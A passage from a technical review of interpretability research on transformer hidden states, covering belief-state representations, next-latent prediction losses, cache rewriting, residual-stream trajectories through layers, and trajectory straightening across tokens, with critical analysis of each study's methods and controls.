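The theory also predicts that a single attention head will fail when x is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, so a token's evidence reverses direction at every step. One head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. Models with one head did perform worse on such data. In models with two heads, one head handled the positive shifts and the other the negative ones. A property of the data predicted how many heads the model needed, which nobody could have inferred from its next-token probabilities.

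The match was closest for a middle range of Mess3 settings and became gradually worse outside it. Mess3 is also unusually convenient, because every sequence of tokens is possible and a token's influence depends mainly on how far back it is. Piotrowski and colleagues expect a similar conflict between optimal updating and parallel attention in large language models, but they did not test models on natural text. In deeper models, later layers can also attend to partial summaries built by earlier layers, so the sum of separate shifts describes at most the first layer.

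### Finding a belief without finding an update

The final vectors of this one-layer model closely follow the Bayesian update across a sequence, although the network never performs that update. At every position it starts again from the token embeddings, adds up the separate shifts and corrects the total. Replacing the final vector at position 10 would therefore leave the one at position 11 unchanged, as long as the next token stayed the same.

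A successful linear probe, such as the regressions above, therefore shows that the information is present in a simple form. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information or computed it from the previous belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their transformers perform Bayesian updates. One could test this by editing a belief at a layer that later tokens can attend to, then checking whether the later beliefs change as the update rule requires.

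A failed linear probe is also inconclusive. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They found linear representations of the beliefs in trained models, so gradient descent seems to favour them even though the task doesn't require them.

### Training the vector to predict its successor

Since next-token training does not guarantee a belief state, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second task. A small network receives the final-layer vector at one position and the next token, and must predict the final-layer vector at the next position. The total loss is

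next-token loss + λ₁ × (error in the predicted vector) + λ₂ × (error in the token probabilities it gives)

Training treats the true next vector as a fixed target, so it pushes the earlier vector to contain the information the small network needs to predict that target. The researchers can discard the small network after training, and the transformer then generates text as usual.

In the language with only two sentences, ACA and BCB, a model that gives A and B the same vector would now be penalized. The small network would have to predict (1, −1) after AC and (1, 1) after BC from identical inputs, and its best compromise, (1, 0), is wrong by 1 each time. The model can't remove this error by making the vectors after AC and BC the same, because they must predict different tokens, so it has to give A and B different vectors.

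Teoh and colleagues prove that a hidden vector is a belief state if it gives the correct probabilities for the next token and, together with that token, gives the correct next vector. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. At the second-to-last position only one token remains, so the first condition is enough. At any earlier position k, the vector gives the probabilities for the next token, and each possible token leads to a known vector at k + 1. If the vector at k + 1 is sufficient for predicting everything after it, so is the vector at k.

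On its own, this theorem adds little for ordinary transformers, because the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues already implies that some function from one vector and token to the next vector almost surely exists. The new loss adds the requirement that a small three-layer network approximate this function. The theorem also does not imply compactness, since a vector that encoded the entire text would meet both conditions. Experiments are needed to determine whether the update becomes simple and the summary short.

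In one experiment, the models trained on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. Another used Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by combining four given numbers with arithmetic. The table compares ordinary training with the new method and with multi-token prediction, which trains extra outputs to predict tokens further ahead. Unless otherwise noted, the new method and multi-token prediction both extended eight steps beyond the usual prediction.

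| Measure | Ordinary | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation after two routes to one place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of dimensions in the vectors | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Countdown accuracy, one step | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
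| Countdown accuracy, eight steps | – | 57.3% | 58.7% |

The fourth row comes closest to testing whether the model forms a state. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination leave the same possibilities open, so a perfect model would always continue them identically and score 1. The new loss closed about a sixth of the gap to a perfect score. It also reduced the number of effective dimensions by two thirds, although multi-token prediction reduced it almost as much.

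In a planning task, the models had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Next-latent models solved nearly all cases on three graph sizes, while every other method failed on at least one.

The benefits largely disappeared on natural language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity (lower is better) was 10.52 with ordinary training, 10.83 with one-step prediction of the next vector and 10.88 with two-step prediction. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests was 58.8%, 58.8% and 59.2%, respectively.

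The small network was more useful as a generator. It can predict a vector, choose a token from it, and use both to predict the next vector, without running the transformer. The transformer then checks the whole draft in one pass. After two-step training, the transformer accepted an average of 4.9 drafted tokens per check on books and 2.8 on code, which made generation 3.3 and 2.4 times faster. So a fixed and fairly simple rule, starting from one hidden vector, can continue ordinary text for several tokens. This doesn't show that the vector holds enough information to predict text much further ahead, since the next few words are often easy to guess from the last few.

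The clearest example of a compact state comes from a version of the five-cup problem. Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 rearrangements and tested them on sequences of 36. The transformers failed on the longer sequences with or without the new loss. But the small network, which used the transformer only to set its starting vector, stayed above 95% accuracy. It had learned a reusable update rule from vectors that the transformer computed in parallel.

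### What the gain says about ordinary training

The additional loss raised Countdown accuracy by more than 20 points. This suggests that next-token training only weakly encourages a compact state, at least on such tasks, because the loss would have changed little if ordinary training already made each vector easy to predict from the one before. The slightly worse perplexity on web text is consistent with this. An ordinary model can leave details in its cache until a later prediction depends on them, and packing them into every vector may make next-token predictions slightly less accurate.

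The gain could have other causes, such as a richer training signal. Next-token training provides one correct answer per position, whereas the new target is hundreds or thousands of numbers that reflect the probabilities of all possible tokens. Teoh and colleagues themselves argue that this lets a model learn more from each example. It may have helped in the graph task, which had only 200,000 training examples.

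Training the model to predict further ahead may also explain some of the gain. Multi-token prediction over eight steps came within 1.4 points of the new method on Countdown, though it doesn't train the vector to predict its successor. The new loss also improved Mamba on the graph task. Mamba already carries a fixed-size state from token to token, so that improvement can't come entirely from adding a recurrence the model lacked.

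When Teoh and colleagues tested the two parts of their loss separately on Countdown, predicting the vector alone gave 50.7% accuracy and matching only the token probabilities gave 38.2%. A richer signal about tokens is therefore not enough to match vector prediction. But the vector is also a rich signal, so the difference may not come from compression. A better control would let the small network attend to all the earlier vectors, which would keep the target just as detailed but remove the need to compress the past into one vector. Researchers could also freeze an ordinary model and a next-latent model, fit the same small network to the vectors of each, and compare the errors.

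Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, tested the loss independently on natural text. They trained models on 10 million words, mostly speech and simple prose, and varied both the training loss and the type of attention. On grammar tests, the new loss had a statistically significant effect, but a smaller one than the type of attention. Models trained with the new loss also predicted human reading measures better and, after fine-tuning, scored higher on five of seven language-understanding tasks. The advantage on natural text was modest, as it was in the larger models.

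### Rewriting the cache

Another approach is to change the cache, which is already an exact state, instead of the hidden vector. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cache stores too much. Ordinary decoding only appends to it, so it keeps the details of every intermediate step even when the next step needs only the result.

Their system adds a small transformer that runs whenever the model finishes a line of reasoning. It rewrites the keys and values of that line and those of the 32 earlier tokens that the line attended to most, without changing the number of entries. The researchers first fine-tuned a language model on mathematical solutions, then froze it and trained only the rewriter, which learned to make the next reasoning step more predictable.

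The rewritten cache is still a state. The combined rule is still autonomous, because a newline token in the text determines when a rewrite happens. But earlier entries no longer stay fixed, and the rewriter can revise the same entry more than once. Information can therefore pass from one rewrite to the next without going through a chosen token, which is a form of recurrence that ordinary decoding lacks.

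The accuracies below compare the fine-tuned model with and without the rewriter on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | GSM8K, without | GSM8K, with | MATH, without | MATH, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 53.8% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.8% | 33.0% | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.8% | 51.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 71.9% | 31.9% | 32.0% |

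The models with a rewriter had an extra round of training as well as extra parameters, so Oomerjee and colleagues ran a second comparison with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, giving both versions the same number of training rounds. The rewriter usually did better on four of the seven test sets, including GSM8K, but ordinary fine-tuning tended to do better on MATH. Part of the gain in the table may therefore come from the additional training. Rewriting at fixed intervals of 16 to 96 tokens worked about as well as rewriting at the end of each line, so the boundaries between reasoning steps don't seem to matter much.

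The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than these results. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Oomerjee and colleagues claim that next-token training pushes the cache to retain more information about the text, and that rewriting lets the model discard what it doesn't need. But even an untrained transformer's cache almost surely determines the whole text, so training can't increase that information. Their inequality rules out an increase from rewriting too, but the amount could stay the same. They didn't measure it because doing so is impractical for such a large cache. They found that the rewriter changed the values considerably and the keys hardly at all, with most of the change in the earliest layers. This shows that the rewriter reorganises the memory, but doesn't establish that it makes the memory more compact.

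### Keeping the trajectory near a line

*ControlJEPA* changes the shape of the position trajectory directly, as part of a wider effort to straighten such trajectories. During fine-tuning it draws a straight line between the final-layer vectors at the start and end of a segment of text, such as an answer. For each vector in between, V is the squared distance from the line divided by the squared length of the segment's chord. The added loss penalises steps that break the condition

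Vₜ₊₁ ≤ γVₜ + τ

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and τ is a small allowance. If every step met the condition, V would never exceed τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, for example, no vector could stray from the line by more than about 0.32 of the chord's length.

Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points over standard fine-tuning on both GSM8K and NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. A competing method that penalises changes of direction scored 6 points lower than this method on GSM8K and 4 points lower on NQ-Open. The researchers tuned three settings of their own method but used the published settings for the competing methods. Accuracy depended heavily on strictness. In one comparison, it was 86.8% with γ = 0.95 and 28.7% with γ = 0.8. If all the vectors in a segment lay exactly on the line, they would differ only in their position along it, and a single number can't encode the variety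 of next-token predictions that a text needs.

Training therefore leaves the condition partly unmet, which makes the mathematical guarantee very loose. The average V is then at most (τ + loss)/(1 − γ). The loss settled near 0.69, so with γ = 0.95 the bound allows an average deviation of up to 3.7 chord lengths. The loss can go below 0.69, although *ControlJEPA* treats that value as its minimum. Its formula, ln(1 + eˣ), equals 0.69 when x is zero and keeps falling as x becomes negative. The measured trajectories did stay closer to the line than those of the rival methods, even during generation, but this doesn't follow from the bound.

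*ControlJEPA* doesn't justify its starting equation, hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ₊₁). A transformer doesn't compute its hidden vectors this way. Teoh and colleagues test whether a simple F could predict them anyway, but *ControlJEPA* does not. Its second equation lets the update also depend on the preceding hidden vectors, which makes it true of any sequence. The loss and its bounds use only the measured values of V, so neither depends on the first equation.

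According to the paper's appendix, training embeds "a global attractor" that corrects drift at each step of generation. But the reference line ends at the segment's last vector, which doesn't exist yet when the model generates the middle. Moving a vector off the line would also affect the next vector only if it changed the chosen token, so the model has no drift to correct. The trajectory can be straight without an attractor. It stays near the line because fine-tuning has changed which vector the model computes for each text.

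## Recorded activations: a token's path through the layers

Anyone with an open model can record a depth trajectory by saving one token's hidden vector after every layer. Researchers usually choose the last token of a text, because its final vector determines the next-token probabilities. The paths look smooth, and paths from different texts run close together. But the residual stream is a running sum, so even an untrained network would produce some of this regularity.

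### Smooth paths and running sums

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded activations from the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,000 short Wikipedia passages. For each passage, they saved the last token's vector before the attention part and before the MLP of each layer, which gave 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They call each of the 4,096 coordinates a unit, a term neuroscientists use for a recorded cell.

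For most units, values at neighbouring snapshots had a correlation above 0.8 across the passages, even in the earliest layers, and the correlation rose with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts found this surprising because nothing in the architecture singles out these coordinates. But high and rising correlations don't require learned structure, because the skip connection copies every coordinate forward before the block adds its correction. The sum of n independent random updates of equal size has a correlation of √(n/(n + 1)) with the sum after one more update, which is 0.71 for n = 1, 0.95 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 50.

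*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates how many statistically distinguishable vectors a token passes through. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, the estimate is less than 5% of the number of layers, or fewer than two vectors in a 32-layer model. The paper attributes the low number to correlated updates and warns against concluding that most layers do nothing.

The distance between successive snapshots grew most steeply in the last third of Llama's layers, and Fernando and Guitchounts call this growth acceleration. But the vectors also grew longer, so a longer step need not mean a larger change of direction. Direction matters most to the next block, and it changed less and less with depth, so the path slows down by that measure.

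Fernando and Guitchounts also report that the mutual information between neighbouring snapshots fell sharply in the early layers while the correlation rose. For normally distributed data, the two should rise together. Their published formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the size of the grid cells. If their code does the same, growing activations would lower the computed mutual information even if the snapshots remained equally informative about each other.

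Fernando and Guitchounts claim that single units follow something like unstable periodic orbits, which are closed paths that a system leaves after the slightest disturbance. They plotted each unit's value against its rate of change, and the curve made an average of 10.74 turns over the 64 snapshots. When they shuffled the order of the layers, the count fell to about zero. But a plot of this kind tends to turn clockwise for any fluctuating quantity, because the value rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative. If a unit's updates were independent random numbers, and the rate at each point were the average of the steps before and after it, which is the usual method, the curve would make √2/8 of a turn per step on average, or about 11 turns in total. A random walk would have been a better control than reordering the plotted points, which destroys the link between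 value and rate and so can't show that the turning is learned.

Findings about single units also depend on the choice of coordinates. Applying the same rotation to the hidden vectors at every layer of Llama, and adjusting the weight matrices to compensate, would change every unit's curve but not the model's outputs. Lengths, angles and the eigenvalues of the Jacobians would stay the same, so findings based on them are safer. Another solution is to choose meaningful coordinates. *SemRF* (2026) describes each hidden vector by its relation to a fixed set of semantic reference points, which makes it possible to measure, for instance, how far later layers undo earlier layers' progress towards an answer.

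### Does a displaced vector return?

Testing for an attractor requires pushing the system away and seeing whether it comes back. Fernando and Guitchounts did this in a two-dimensional plane. They pooled the vectors from all layers and used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these vary most. They laid a grid over the plane, typically 10 by 10 points, and converted each point back into a full vector of 4,096 numbers. While the model processed a single line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, they replaced its hidden vector at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with one of these grid vectors and let the remaining layers run.

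After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the vector tended to move back towards its undisturbed path. After replacements at layer 0, it often ended far away, and the effect was even more drastic at layer 31. However, the paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour "in the lower layers".

The set-up explains part of this pattern. Layer 31 is the last one, so the vector had only one block in which to return. At layer 0, the replacements came from a plane fitted to vectors from all layers, and those from later layers are much longer. Many replacements were probably far too long for layer 0, and the later updates may have been too small to bring them back.

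The results for the middle layers show that later layers can partly correct a large displacement, at least for this sentence and in these two dimensions. Calling this an attractor would require more evidence. The replaced vector could return in the plane and still differ in the other 4,094 dimensions. A single prompt is also not enough to tell whether the vector returned to that prompt's own path or to an average path shared by all texts. In the second case, the model would have lost information specific to the sentence instead of correcting an error. Because motion through depth is non-autonomous, as Jaca and colleagues also note, the experiment could at most show contraction over a stated number of layers.

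*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar test on more models. About an eighth of the way through the layers, the researchers turned the part of the vector in a narrow, prediction-related subspace almost completely away from its original direction. By the second-to-last layer, it was 0.19 to 1.72 degrees from that direction in seven dense models. The gap was 1.76 to 4.70 degrees in three other models, including Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs. On a more diverse set of prompts, the gap reached about 30 degrees in the largest of these three models.

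A small final angle could mean that later layers actively corrected the difference between two vectors, or that they added the same much larger update to both. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart. If later layers add the same update of length 50 to both, at right angles to each, the angle between them shrinks to 1.6 degrees, but they are still 1.41 apart. To demonstrate active correction, the researchers would have to show that the distance shrank as well.

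*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) uses the term "attractor basins" for the way representations with related meanings converge across layers, but recorded convergence alone can't show that an attractor exists.

Farid looked for another kind of convergence, in which all the tokens in a text cluster together, as the particle theorems predict. The measure is the length of the mean of the tokens' normalised vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they point in many different directions. In GPT-2 with random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve blocks, as the theorems suggest. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. Farid suggests that the learned weights and MLPs may oppose clustering, but did not test this.

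### How layers treat a small change

Jacobians describe the effect of a very small change to the hidden state in any direction. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed them for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They also included OLMo before any training, a control that their 2025 recordings lacked.

Fernando and Guitchounts describe layers that gradually change from mostly rotating their input to being nearly symmetric. A symmetric matrix such as [2 0; 0 1] stretches the vector (1, 0) along its own direction, to (2, 0). The matrix [0 1; 2 0] stretches the same vector by the same amount but also turns it, to (0, 2). For each layer, they took the 64 input directions it stretches most and measured their overlap with the corresponding output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated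 directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

"Rotation" is a loose term for what the early layers do, because a true rotation preserves every length and these Jacobians stretch some directions about a million times more than others. Fernando and Guitchounts also point out that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which indicates rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. But the share is almost 99% in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers, which has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average.

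The symmetry of the late layers comes mostly from the skip connection. The Jacobian of x + F(x) is the identity matrix, which is symmetric, plus the Jacobian of F. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The symmetry therefore disappears without the skip connection, which suggests that the skip connection causes it, although they present the result as ruling this out. The size of F's Jacobian relative to the full Jacobian also fell with depth, from 0.963 to 0.518. Growth in the length of the vectors would produce such a decline on its own, because a change of the same size rotates a longer vector less and so has less effect on F.

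The untrained OLMo supports this reading. Training reduced the average overlap from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late layers. It therefore made the layers less symmetric, especially in the first two thirds of the model.

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians together to see how a change at one layer affects the final vector. They summarised each product by its effective rank,

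exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total squared stretching. If two directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is 2. In Llama it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For the whole of OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training narrowed the channel about eightfold. As a further check, they took the part of each Llama Jacobian that its eigenvalues don't account for and replaced it with random numbers of the same overall size. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 216, which suggests that the narrowing depends on learned structure.

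The result shows that Llama is far more sensitive to a few of its 4,096 input directions than to the rest. They conclude that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end", but effective rank doesn't count how many directions affect the output. If four directions have shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the effective rank is 1.2, yet a change in any of the four still reaches the output.

A bigger limitation is that these Jacobians leave out the rest of the text. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each recorded vector through an isolated copy of the block, as if it were the only token, so attention could give weight only to that token. In the running model, a change to the vector also changes its query, and therefore how much information it takes from each earlier token. The products therefore describe how a token's vector would pass through the layers if it had no context.

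Farid kept the context. The experiment treated each block as a map on all the vectors of a 16-token text, and followed two small Pythia models through their public training checkpoints. For each layer, Farid estimated the largest factor by which it stretches any small change, took the logarithm, and subtracted the logarithm of the growth in the hidden vectors' length. This correction removes the apparent expansion that comes from longer vectors. The averages over eight prompts were:

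| Measure | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of a single layer, corrected for growth | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack per layer, uncorrected | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Whole-stack stretching as a share of the sum over layers | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In the smaller model, the stretch along a typical layer's most sensitive direction grew from about 2-fold to about 10-fold during training. The stretch across the whole model changed much less, because the layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Each doubles one coordinate, but together they change nothing. The last row of the table would be 1 if each layer's most stretched output direction lined up with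 the next layer's most sensitive input direction, and it fell during training. In Llama, too, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the leading output directions of one layer matched the leading input directions of the next no better than chance.

Farid's exponents describe only the most sensitive direction, so a large value doesn't mean most nearby paths separate. The exponents are compatible with Fernando and Guitchounts' narrowing, in which a few directions grow and most fade. In the smaller model, the whole-stack exponent settled within the first 3% of training, while the exponents of individual layers kept rising. Anyone measuring only single layers would have concluded that the model was still becoming much more sensitive.

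### Replacing the layers with a simple equation

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for a short equation that could predict a token's path through the layers without running the network. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and recorded the vector of each piece's last token after every layer. The paths stayed close together. Keeping only the 256 directions in which the vectors varied most after each layer preserved most of the model's next-token distribution.

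At any layer, the vectors from all the pieces form a cloud that is longer in some directions than in others. From one layer to the next, the cloud turns and stretches. Sarfati and colleagues apply the same turn and stretch to each individual vector and add a random term:

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w

Here R(t) contains the axes of the cloud at layer t, ordered from most to least spread, and Λ contains the factors by which the spread along each axis changes over the next τ layers. w is Gaussian noise with a variance of about 0.64 e^(0.18(t + τ)) in each coordinate, so the variance grows by about 20% per layer.

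Sarfati and colleagues state in a footnote that the paths are "completely deterministic" and that the noise term w accounts for the error in their linear approximation. This term represents the nonlinear part of each block and everything attention brings in from the other 49 tokens. A conference abstract on later work, *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, omits this distinction and refers to "stochastic trajectories inside modern large language models".

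It is less clear how well the equation predicts an individual path. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier to tell predicted vectors from real ones, and it was right only 46% to 61% of the time. But they built the map from the axes and spreads of the real cloud at both layers, so the predicted cloud would have the right shape and orientation even if each text landed in the wrong part of it.

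The variance of the measured noise depended only on the layer being predicted, so forecasts of layer 20 were about as inaccurate from layer 19 as from layer 10. If noise accumulated from layer to layer, as expected in a random process, the shorter forecast would be much better. Noise does accumulate in the continuous version of the equation, which gives only about a sixth of the measured variance for a one-layer forecast. The equation therefore poorly describes how one vector leads to the next, although it summarizes well how the bundle widens.

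The bundle reflects training. With random weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the noise formula no longer fitted. When Sarfati and colleagues reset only the last twelve layers, the vectors stopped travelling at layer 12 and spread out around that point. They found the same pattern of turning, stretching and noise in Llama 2, Mistral and two Llama 3.2 models, except at the last layer of the three newer models. Sequences of random tokens followed a path close to that of real sentences, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. The shared path therefore contains little information about a text's meaning, which Sarfati and colleagues suggest lies in each text's deviation from the average path.

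Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, tried an equation without a noise term. Koopman theory makes a nonlinear rule linear by following suitable functions of the state. The rule x → x², for example, becomes simple doubling if one follows ln x. Finding such functions for a language model is difficult, and Kayal and Dashti got their best results with the hidden vector itself. Their method then amounts to finding the matrix A that best fits

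xₗ₊₁ ≈ A xₗ

They fitted one matrix for all layers to 100 prompts from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU test. This is demanding because the layers have different weights. In Qwen2.5-3B, the prediction missed the next vector by an average of 18% of its length. By their measure, the matrix explained about 99% of the variance in the middle layers, 73% at the last layer and none at the first. They found similar profiles in six other models and concluded that the map from layer to layer is nearly linear.

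Much of this accuracy comes from the running sum. On five subjects, the matrix had an average error of 19.0%, compared with 24.5% for predicting that the vector wouldn't change. The matrix therefore removed only about a fifth of the error. Kayal and Dashti also cite the failure of a nonlinear method as support for linearity, but its best error was 64%, far worse than predicting no change, so it was probably a bad fit. Each prediction also started from the true previous vector, which kept errors from building up, so the results don't show that the matrix could predict a whole path.

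The matrices do carry information about the subject. Kayal and Dashti compared the 50 most important directions in each matrix and found that a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. Matrices fitted to separate halves of the prompts identified the same subject 97% of the time. Each subject's average hidden vector might do equally well, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test this. They also did not intervene on the directions they found. Farid proposes testing whether such a matrix can predict the effect of an intervention several layers later, which would be more revealing.

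### What the path leaves out

Recognising correct answers is a practical test of the path's usefulness. *Truth as a Trajectory* uses only the differences between successive layers, and *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) builds on this method. Subtraction removes much of the information about wording and topic that stays constant, so a detector trained on one set of questions may work better on others. But it also removes the vector's location. A step of +1 could start from 2 or from 200, and may be right in one place and wrong in the other. *Reasoning Errors* therefore argues that motion "under-determines the computation".

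The researchers trained detectors on activations from Llama 3.1 8B to pick the correct answer from a list. One detector used only displacements. Another also used the approximate region that the answer's vector occupied and its direction at six layers. The table compares their average accuracy on question sets excluded from their training with that of a linear probe on a single layer.

| Training set | One layer | Displacements | Displacements and location |
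|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 55.3% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

Motion alone transferred better than a single vector in five of six cases, which is evidence that the path contains something useful. Adding location helped every time, by 7 to 12 points. The displacements lose very little in principle, since adding them to the token's embedding gives back every later vector. The detector evidently didn't reconstruct the location from them, so the improvement reflects what a detector can learn as much as what the path contains.

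On three of the four factual test sets, a simpler method was more accurate than the full detector. The probability that Llama assigned to each answer identified the correct one in 57.9%, 72.3% and 74.6% of cases, compared with 51.9%, 58.2% and 69.5% for the detector. The detector led by two points on the fourth set and by a wide margin on the reasoning questions.

Even a token's complete path doesn't reveal which parts of the model produced it, because each step is a sum over many attention heads or MLP neurons. A step of (3, 0) could come from one head that adds (3, 0), or from two heads that add (5, 2) and (−2, −2). The path is the same in both cases, but switching off one head would have different effects. Circuit analysis follows the contributions of particular heads and MLPs, so it can identify which component made a change and which earlier token supplied the information.

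This matters most when the cause lies at another position in the text. The blog post *how a llm thinks* summarises work Anthropic published in March 2025, which traced a model's computations using a simplified replacement for it. When writing a rhyming poem, the model chose the final word of a line before beginning the line, then wrote the rest to fit. The depth trajectory at the end of the line could show the vector approaching the rhyming word, but not that the model had selected the word many tokens earlier.

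## Recorded activations: hidden vectors across successive tokens

A position trajectory follows one layer's hidden vectors from token to token, so it can show at which words the vectors change direction. In trained models, these paths bend less in the middle layers than in the first. Some researchers think this makes the next token easier to predict. But text is already ordered, and recorded activations reflect both that order and whatever the model adds.

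### Measuring curvature

Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be one layer's hidden vectors for successive tokens. The step from one to the next is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

cₖ = arccos((vₖ · vₖ₊₁) / (|vₖ| |vₖ₊₁|))

For example, a path through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the steps (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The first two have a dot product of 1 and lengths of 1 and √2, so the cosine is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees. The last two have a dot product of 0, so the angle is 90 degrees, and the average curvature is 67.5 degrees. The average is 0 degrees for a straight path and 180 degrees for one that reverses direction at every step.

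If the points come in random order, the average turn is 120 degrees. Any three points form a triangle, and the path turns at the middle point by 180 degrees minus the triangle's angle there. Each corner is equally likely to be the middle point, so that angle averages 60 degrees and the turn averages 120. Rodrigues and Putze (2026), in *Local Temporal Contrasts on Human Motion Data Induce a Latent Geometry*, make a similar point about the cosine, whose baseline is −0.5 rather than zero. An average of 90 degrees is typical of a random walk, in which each step is independent of the last but each point lies near the one before.

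### The straightening hypothesis

If hidden vectors follow a straight path in even steps, adding the last step to the current vector gives the next one. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, proposed that next-token training pushes models towards such paths. They took the idea from research on vision, where experiments suggested that the brain turns the irregular pixel changes of a video into a straighter sequence of activity.

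In one study, researchers ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The average curvature of the hidden-state trajectories fell by roughly 10 degrees between the first layer and the middle ones, and rose again near the output for many sentences. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change. Larger models straightened the trajectories more. Among 12-layer models trained on different amounts of text, training on one million tokens had almost no effect on curvature, and the gains in straightening stopped at about 100 million tokens.

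These paths are only relatively straight. Even at layer 20, most of the sentence averages that Hosseini and Fedorenko plot for the angle between successive steps are above 100 degrees. If steps are equal in length, repeating the last step predicts the next vector better than assuming no movement only when the angle is below 60 degrees. At 110 degrees, repeating the last step misses by 1.64 step lengths, while assuming no movement misses by 1. Extrapolating the whole vector this way would therefore work badly. Part of the vector could still follow a smoother path, and *Priors in Time* found that the component predictable from earlier tokens moves smoothly.

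Hosseini and Fedorenko also had GPT-2 XL continue 5,815 sentences from their first three tokens by greedy decoding. Its continuations had straighter paths than the original sentences, with the largest difference around layer 20. The researchers call this perhaps the most direct test of their hypothesis. However, it compares different texts, and greedy decoding favours common, predictable wording. Human-written sentences with more predictable words also had straighter paths.

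They acknowledge another explanation for all of these results. Predicting language requires information that changes slowly, such as the topic, and a vector that stores such information will move more smoothly even if the model never extrapolates. They suggest training models on artificial data in which the useful context varies in length. If straightening appeared only with long contexts, slowly changing information would be the better explanation.

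### Context length and type of task

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested the hypothesis on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. They measured straightening as the curvature at the first layer minus the curvature at a later one. Straightening peaked between layers 15 and 25 on 600 narrative passages, and shuffling the tokens within each passage greatly reduced it.

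In a second test, they placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model the words visited by a random walk. They then measured five-token walks that had not occurred before. After a long context of up to 1,024 tokens, the model gave higher scores to words next to the current one on the grid, and the paths in the middle layers were straighter by 0.75 standard deviations. Across five context lengths, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores of neighbouring words. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it rests on five averages that all rise with context.

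The grid results do not favour extrapolation, because the model may have straightened the path simply by learning which words are neighbours. Away from the edges, a random walk continues straight a quarter of the time, turns left or right half the time and reverses the remaining quarter, so its average angle is 90 degrees. If the model's vectors changed from representing unrelated words to representing places on the grid, their curvature would fall from about 120 degrees towards 90, even though the last step of a random walk gives no clue to the direction of the next one.

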